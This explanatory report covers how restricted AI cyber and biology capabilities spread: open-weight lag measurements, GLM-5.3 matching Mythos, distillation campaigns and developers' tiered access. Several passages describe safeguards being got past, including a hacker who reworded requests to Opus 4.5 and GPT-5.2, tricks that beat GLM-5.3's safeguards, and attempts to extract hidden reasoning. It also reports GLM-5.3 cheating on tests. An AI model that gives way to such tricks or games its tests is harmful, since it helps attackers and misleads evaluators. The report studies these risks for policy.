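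Some groups built their own versions of AlphaFold 3 before DeepMind released its code. The Chinese company Baidu published its reimplementation, HelixFold3, in late August, and the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on 9 September. On a standard test of predicting how drug-like molecules fit into proteins, Chai Discovery reported a success rate of 77% for Chai-1, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. DeepMind released its code on 11 November and made the weights available to academics on request. A week later, an MIT team published Boltz-1, which companies could also use.

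These cases differed in too many ways to attribute the longer delays to secrecy alone. The teams that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 had its predecessor's open code, a public database of protein structures and detailed pseudocode (a step-by-step outline of the program) in the *Nature* paper. Few AI developers could copy IBM's approach, because a company has to disclose that a model exists if it wants to sell it or have other firms use it to fix their software.

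### How cheaper training spreads a capability

The cost of copying a result falls whether or not its custodian keeps quiet. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled the consequences. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on computing to train a model, and *p* the model's performance. Then

*p* = *f*ₜ(*i*)

where *f*ₜ rises over time because chips get cheaper and better training methods need fewer calculations. This has two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders also move ahead. Pilz and his co-authors adapted the pair from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which had described the same two effects for training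 data.

In an illustration by Pilz and colleagues, a large developer is the first to reach some "Capability X", a mid-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the large developer has something much better. A custodian can therefore expect others to reach the capability it is restricting now, but by then it will probably have a stronger model that it can use for defence. Pilz and colleagues warned that a stronger model may not be enough where attack is easier than defence. Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly weaker one. The lead also shrinks where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, which software has done almost perfectly since the early 2000s.

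The rates they cite allow a rough estimate of how long followers must wait. The computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, and the calculations needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these halve the cost of a given result every 6.5 months. Actual prices fit this fairly well. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is a halving every 6.3 months. If the leader spent *R* times as much as a follower can afford, the follower's wait in months is

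*T* = 6.5 log₂ *R*

A company with half the leader's budget waits 6.5 months, and one with a tenth of it waits 22 months.

Developers of language models have caught up faster than this. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on a general capability index. At the image-recognition rate, developers would have needed more than two and a half years to reduce the required calculations by a factor of eleven. Epoch labels its computing estimate for GPT-5 "speculative", and training methods for language models may be improving faster. Some of the difference may also come from distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of another.

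In the basic model, developers' budgets stay constant, everyone has the same training methods, and developers can use only models they trained themselves. Relaxing the first two assumptions favours the leaders, who have raised their spending fastest and stopped publishing how they train. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Other developers benefit if they can use models they didn't train, because once one company publishes its weights, the rest don't have to pay for training.

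### Measuring the open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is how many months the best open-weight model is behind the best closed one on a given measure. To calculate it, an evaluator tests a new open-weight model, finds the first closed model that did equally well, and counts the months between their release dates.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first comparison of open-weight and frontier models on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

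One part of the evaluation had 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website or breaking a code. AISI graded 18 as suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

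AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks on their own. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

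AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had not tuned its set-up for the open-weight models, so they may be slightly more capable than their scores indicate. More importantly, the closed models they matched all dated from February 2026 or earlier. That April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

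Other evaluators have reported similar figures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, but its overall capabilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Lyptus Research estimated the cyber lag at 5.7 months in a study with 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

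Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag for these models of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index for hacking. The best open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

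| Evaluator | What it measured | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | Cyber capability | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Lyptus Research | 291 cyber tasks | Open models generally | 5.7 |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
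| Epoch AI | General index | Average since January 2026 | 4 |

The lag varies partly with the choice of test. Epoch found a longer lag on hacking than on general capability, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, so neither ability reliably spreads first. The lag also depends on what developers choose to train. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot said it had deliberately weakened the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026)). The best open-weight model for general work may therefore be a poor guide to the hacking ability that attackers can download.

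The lag is shortest on the day a new open-weight model comes out and grows until the next one. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks when it came out in June. If no better open-weight model had followed, the lag would have been about six months by August, assuming closed models kept improving. An average over several months therefore tends to be higher than a measurement on release day. A burst of progress in closed models also lengthens the lag until an open-weight model matches it. AISI and Epoch used different tests and models, so AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months and Epoch's later estimate of 6 to 7 don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

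The scores are imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, which was eight months old by then, and the top is above the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. Some of this uncertainty affects all the models alike, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the interval suggests, but a difference of a month or two between published lags means little.

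### From a lag in scores to preparation time

AISI treats the open-weight lag as a window in which defenders can prepare. The lag is a convenient estimate of preparation time, but it can be too long or too short. It starts when a closed model is released, while preparation starts with the first restricted use, which may be months earlier. It ends when an open-weight model gets the same score, though attackers may have what they need well before or after that.

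Outsiders may not have to wait for open weights if a rival company sells a comparable closed model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The developer of a closed model can block harmful requests and ban users, but users can get around these safeguards. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest ability in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

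Uren thought the hacker could have done the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, and concluded that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". His example is good evidence that routine break-ins no longer require the best models, but weaker evidence against restricting access to Mythos's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. A restriction can still delay attackers from gaining that ability, even if ordinary criminals already have all the help they need.

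Attackers can also make up for a weaker model by spending more on it. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens, the model went from managing tasks that take a person 3.1 hours to managing tasks that take 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that this task length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress. If open-weight models benefit as much, a patient attacker could more than make up for their lag. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI paid roughly $85 for a full-length network attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated that it would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

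Better tools have a similar effect. The consultancy Booz Allen compared 18 American and Chinese models on their ability to find flaws and carry out attacks. It also tested models connected to an attack harness, software that gives a model hacking tools and helps it recover from mistakes. According to CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), Claude Sonnet scored 13 on its own, against 80 for Claude Mythos, but with the harness it performed comparably to Mythos. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it has an interest in alarming results. Still, if a harness can improve a weaker model this much without retraining, measuring the lag between models without harnesses leaves out one way it can catch up.

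However, test scores can overstate a model's ability. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular had caught the model cheating. Developers can also train on tasks that resemble well-known tests, which raises scores more than it raises real ability. And real companies, unlike AISI's simulated ones, have staff who notice intruders. An open-weight model may therefore be less useful to an attacker than the closed model whose scores it has matched, and defenders may have more time than the lag suggests.

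Individuals may also have to wait for a model that fits on a computer they can afford. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best AI systems within a year. This lag is longer than those in the table, although an attacker with some money can rent a bigger machine.

### Anthropic's forecast and GLM-5.3

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have "Mythos-class models" within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. The forecast appeared in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about the partner programme for Mythos Preview. The forecast window opened on 2 December 2026 and closes in June 2027.

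The first rivals appeared well before access opened. By 23 June, OpenAI's specialised hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was outperforming Mythos 5, a later model in Anthropic's series, on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). For a while, open-weight models looked much further behind. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could build working attacks from known flaws (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

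Three weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, with a score of 84.5%. Z.ai considered the model risky enough to restrict, so it withheld the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first. It then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and alter the model, as described in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This release came less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and less than three months after the forecast.

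On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) recalled the company's earlier concern that others would match Mythos Preview and said that "those models have now arrived". It found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards switched on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous, but CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

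It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own tests, it came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026). It looked weaker on longer attacks. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Epoch's cyber index also suggests a remaining gap. Counting Barry's 6 to 7 months back from GLM-5.3's August release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

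The forecast was therefore too cautious about when the first rivals would appear, but right that somebody would release such a model without effective safeguards. Its claim about "many" companies was still unproven in early December. The evidence is good for OpenAI, fairly good for Z.ai and poor for Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was far behind and whose next model was deliberately made weaker at hacking. In Booz Allen's original ranking, Mythos scored 80, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46, and only Mythos completed an entire attack without help. CBINEWS reported that Booz Allen nonetheless expected most of the other 17 models to catch up within six months. An addendum to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) has since revised the rankings.

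GPT-5.6 Sol's low score is hard to reconcile with reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5. The two results come from different tests, and OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive, so it may attempt tasks that a general-purpose model refuses. "Mythos-class" has no agreed definition, so anyone counting the companies with such models in June 2027 will first have to choose a test.

GLM-5.3 also let people see what happens when a capability like Mythos's becomes freely available. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He added that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had got out in April. A rush of critical software flaws and reported hacks followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about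 open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make.

GLM-5.3 can do real damage. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that, for about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 could produce a web page that steals files from anyone who visits it in the Firefox browser. Lambert replied that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and that finding a flaw is only one step towards harm.

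But his conclusion about April doesn't follow from what happened in September. By the time anyone could download GLM-5.3, Anthropic's partners had been searching their software with Mythos Preview for nearly five months. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic admitted that checking and patching flaws was slower than finding them, so many may still have been open when GLM-5.3 came out, but almost all of them would have been open if Mythos had leaked in April.

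## Recovering the withheld part from what was released

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai's researchers gave security puzzles to the best model of an American lab other than Anthropic and collected its solutions, which helped them build GLM-5.3. The lab kept the model's weights secret but sold access to its answers. Any partial release carries the risk that outsiders will recover what was withheld, because the published part narrows their search.

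Suppose a method has ten steps, each with five plausible options, and only one combination works. Someone starting from nothing has about 9.8 million combinations to try. If a paper gives seven of the steps, 125 combinations remain, and a specialist who can rule out three of the five options at each missing step has only eight left. If they try the remaining combinations in random order, an ordinary reader needs 63 attempts on average and the specialist 4.5. Suppose each attempt costs $5,000 and takes one week. The ordinary reader would then need an average of $315,000 and more than a year, and the specialist $22,500 and about a month.

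The search is even shorter if readers can test each missing step separately. The ordinary reader then needs about nine attempts instead of 63. A software fix can similarly shorten an attacker's search by showing which lines of code were faulty.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but others can use the same method to copy a developer's model without permission.

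The copier starts with a model it already has and a large set of questions. It sends the questions to the teacher, saves the replies and throws out the bad ones. It then trains the student to predict each remaining reply one token at a time. For a question *x* and a reply made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

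where *q* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token that the student thought 10% likely adds 2.3 to the total, and one it thought 90% likely adds only 0.1, so the student changes most where it disagrees with the teacher. A bare answer contains few tokens to learn from. A reply that includes the teacher's reasoning can contain thousands, and they show how to reach the answer, so copiers want the reasoning most.

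DeepSeek did this openly with its own model in January 2025. The company had its large R1 model write about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them, and trained several smaller open-weight models on those that remained (TheSequence, 2026, *The Trace Is the Teacher*). A copier may need far fewer solutions. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) got strong results in difficult mathematics by training a model on tens of thousands of samples distilled from OpenAI's o1.

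### The reported campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the company reported further campaigns and put the number of labs at seven.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
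|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The seventh lab, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek got questions more cheaply by secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude. They showed the customers Claude's replies and saved exchanges for training.

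These are Anthropic's own counts, and they change as it investigates. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab was responsible for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September figure is five times higher, partly because it counts exchanges through the end of July.

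OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign whose operators manipulated the company's models into repeating reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. They did not break its encryption or get into a database. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

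That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calling distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, months after R1 came out.

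The Chinese reply is that distillation is a standard technique and that the accusations are an attempt to hold back competitors. In June, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's industry research institute, making this argument in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian is right that the technique is standard, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts and stolen payment details.

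### What the developers have done about it

Both companies now show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of all of it. Copiers have responded by trying to trick the models into revealing the full text. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, described several defences. The company trains its models to refuse requests to reveal their reasoning, and a separate filter checks the models' outputs, including commands sent to other software, for leaked reasoning. If a user edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed it. Anthropic introduced a similar control for new accounts with Fable 5.1.

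OpenAI tested its defences with six AI attackers. Xinzhiyuan's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reported that the attackers extracted hidden reasoning from an earlier turn of a conversation 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. For the current turn, the rates were 22.9% and 0.9%. This is a large improvement, but a copier needs only a few methods that work. At a success rate of 0.2%, 12,000 attempts would still produce about 24 successful ones, which the copier could reuse until the developer noticed.

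The developers also look for bulk collection. A single request for a careful data analysis looks innocent, so Anthropic searches for thousands of similar requests across linked accounts. It tries to trace them to one organisation and close all the accounts together. It can also demand proof of identity. OpenAI has banned thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others. The copiers plan for these measures. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

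Blocking most of the traffic may not be enough to prevent copying. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of Alibaba's exchanges, the remaining 1.5 million would still be nearly twice the number of solutions that DeepSeek used to train its smaller models, although not every exchange makes good training data. Copiers can also bypass the developer by buying saved conversations from resellers. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) thought this route much harder to stop.

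Some of these defences make the product worse for honest customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objected that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an autonomous program is going wrong. The three US agencies recommended subtly altering replies to suspected copiers, but a customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers with no explanation.

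### How much ability a copy gains

OpenAI trained two student models from the same base model. One learned from a teacher model's exact reasoning, and the other from the summaries and final answers that users can see. The first generally did better on cybersecurity tests. Both then had a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Afterwards, the first student was still ahead when both could reason at length, but the second was slightly ahead when they had to be brief. This suggests that hiding the reasoning reduces what a copier gains, but that further training can make up part of the difference. Copiers can also train a model to write plausible reasoning from an answer and a summary, and students learn from this substitute too.

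The copier's resources also matter. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, noted that a student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on how much computing power it has for training. Anthropic similarly argued in February that distillation at scale still requires advanced chips. Small models may also fail to follow a strong teacher's long reasoning, so a copier can't make up for a weak student just by collecting more text.

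A model trained on data from another model can fail to pick up its most dangerous abilities. The US agencies wrote that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. Yet in the joint British and American tests in July, Kimi K3 was far behind the top American models at building working attacks. Fable's safeguards may explain some of this. Z.ai also tried to copy Fable's hacking ability, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results and switched to models its staff thought were less well protected.

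GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview without using Mythos's outputs, as far as anyone knows. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. The US agencies reported that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, a rival model with strong hacking skills, and Z.ai had also trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks. Restricting access to Mythos appears to have protected its outputs, but other companies were selling outputs from models that were nearly as useful for distillation.

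Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the official disclosures don't measure it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued that distillation makes Chinese developers even faster followers. That fits the short lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, but fast followers also benefit from published research and cheaper training. A White House memo described by ASIS International warned only that copies could appear to match the originals "on select benchmarks".

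Anthropic's experiments suggest that removing dangerous subjects from a teacher model's replies gives limited protection. The company found that a distilled model could help with biological or cyber threats even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either, because it had picked up general reasoning. Anthropic gave no figures and has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, but its finding also raises the question of whether leaving dangerous subjects out of a model's original training gives similarly limited protection.

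### Biology models trained without hazardous data

Evo 2 is a model trained on about nine trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, from all domains of life. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. They wanted to publish a model that would be useful for most of biology but poor at tasks that might help someone design a dangerous virus. ESM3's developers left viral proteins out of the training data for their protein model.

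The omissions had the intended effect at first. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) noted that both models did worse on tests involving the omitted viruses or proteins. Studies have since found that outsiders can partly undo such omissions once the weights are public.

Supporters of omission reply that it still raises the cost and skill that misuse requires. A user can't simply ask the published model for what is missing, and anyone who tries to restore it needs the expertise to judge the result. The evidence so far shows only partial recovery. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes the ability that researchers regained in Evo 2 as "modest", although it concludes that filtering data is insufficient on its own. Turning a computer prediction into a working organism also takes laboratory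 skill, which remains a substantial barrier.

Omission hinders defenders, too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus might evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A model with little information about human viruses is less useful for that work. The restriction also covers only one model, while many others are available. Chan and colleagues cited an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

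Bloomfield and colleagues favour controlling access to the most worrying new data before AI developers can get it, which would make a gap in a public model harder to fill. They acknowledge that this approach assumes a model needs data about something to become good at it. If future models can work out the missing biology from related data, leaving data out will protect less, even if nobody tries to fill the gap.

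### Papers with details removed

If a risky paper is published without its methods, as in the H5N1 proposal, readers still learn from the conclusion that the result is possible and roughly what kind of work produced it. A specialist in the same field already knows the usual methods, can guess which ones a colleague would have tried, and may have the equipment to check. This specialist is the reader in the earlier example who has eight combinations left to try.

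A less skilled reader doesn't know the options for filling in what was withheld and may not recognise a mistake. Connor Leahy had free computing and most of the code he needed to copy GPT-2, but his model was still poor. The groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 without its code were specialists, and they succeeded within months.

AI may now be giving more readers the skill to recover what was withheld. Chan and colleagues expected experts in neighbouring fields to use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. The evidence that AI helps is strongest for work on a computer. In one 2026 study they cited, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as those with only the internet. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%.

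Models have changed hands-on laboratory work less. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although novices with access made somewhat more progress on the intermediate steps. Models have improved considerably since then, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones. Removing written details probably still stops readers who lack laboratory experience, but now because they would struggle to carry out the missing steps, which a model may be able to suggest.

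Partial release works only when the missing part is hard to reconstruct even for someone who has the rest. The effort behind the original work is a poor guide, since most of it may have gone into discoveries that the custodian then published. A better guide is how hard reconstruction would be for the most capable likely reader, given everything that reader can get, including from other people. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's training code in February 2019, but by that summer students at Brown could adapt the training code for Grover.

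## How AI developers decide to widen access

An AI developer can also loosen a restriction itself, often in steps so small that no single one seems to end it. Anthropic changed the terms of access to its Mythos models ten times in the eight months after it announced the first one. Most of the changes let more people in, but one shut everyone out for nearly three weeks.

### Mythos and Fable, April to November 2026

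The restriction on Mythos Preview began on 7 April with Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, but wanted its users eventually to have "Mythos-class models at scale". It said it first needed to make progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and planned to try new safeguards on a less risky model. It gave no date and did not specify how good the safeguards would have to be.

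| 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 opens to the public; existing partners can move to Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both new models after a US government order |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
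| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 21 August | Business customers can scan their own code with Mythos 5 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 blocks fewer requests; Mythos 5.1 stays restricted |
| 6 October | Security professionals, including individuals, can apply for Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | Version 5.2 of both models, at a lower price |
| 30 November | Verified US public-sector teams get Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service |

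Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. On Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check each exchange for signs of misuse. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Its partners got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. The June launch therefore gave users most of the model's capabilities but kept the restriction on hacking.

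On the evening of Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company's other models stayed available, apparently including Mythos Preview. If so, the order removed public access to a model with strong safeguards, while partners in other countries could still use an older model with fewer safeguards.

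The order came after officials learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a launch partner. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding work.

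Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access would start returning on 1 July. Fable had been public for three days before the order and was unavailable for almost three weeks after it. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its remaining American and foreign partners.

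From August, Anthropic widened access to the hacking skills themselves, first by giving customers the results without direct access to the model. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest danger comes from a user who can steer a model directly, and that someone who receives only a list of flaws or a suggested patch can do much less harm. It began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code, and started working with other security companies to build the model into their tools.

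In October, Anthropic offered the model itself to people who could verify their identity. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access. The programme previously had a single level and covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
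| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

In June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Four months later, an independent researcher could apply for access to a Mythos model with a paid subscription, a passport and a description of their security work, and hope for an answer in two days. Individuals could get only the lowest level of access, which doesn't cover writing attack code, but Anthropic had stopped choosing authorised users one organisation at a time and had begun processing applications.

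By November, Anthropic was presenting its two-version arrangement as routine. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it offered Fable to all users and invited organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through separate programmes.

### OpenAI's route

OpenAI began with individual applicants. In February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, under which its models refuse fewer requests from security professionals who verify their identity. In April it announced plans to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Throughout, it sold its general models to the public and kept the more permissive versions, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, for people it had vetted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described this group as vetted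 researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

The US government also influenced OpenAI's releases. GPT-5.6 Sol went first to a launch group that the government had approved. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defence also sorts users into tiers and gives more permissive tools to those it has checked more closely. When Anthropic introduced its three levels in October, the two companies had reached much the same arrangement from opposite starting points.

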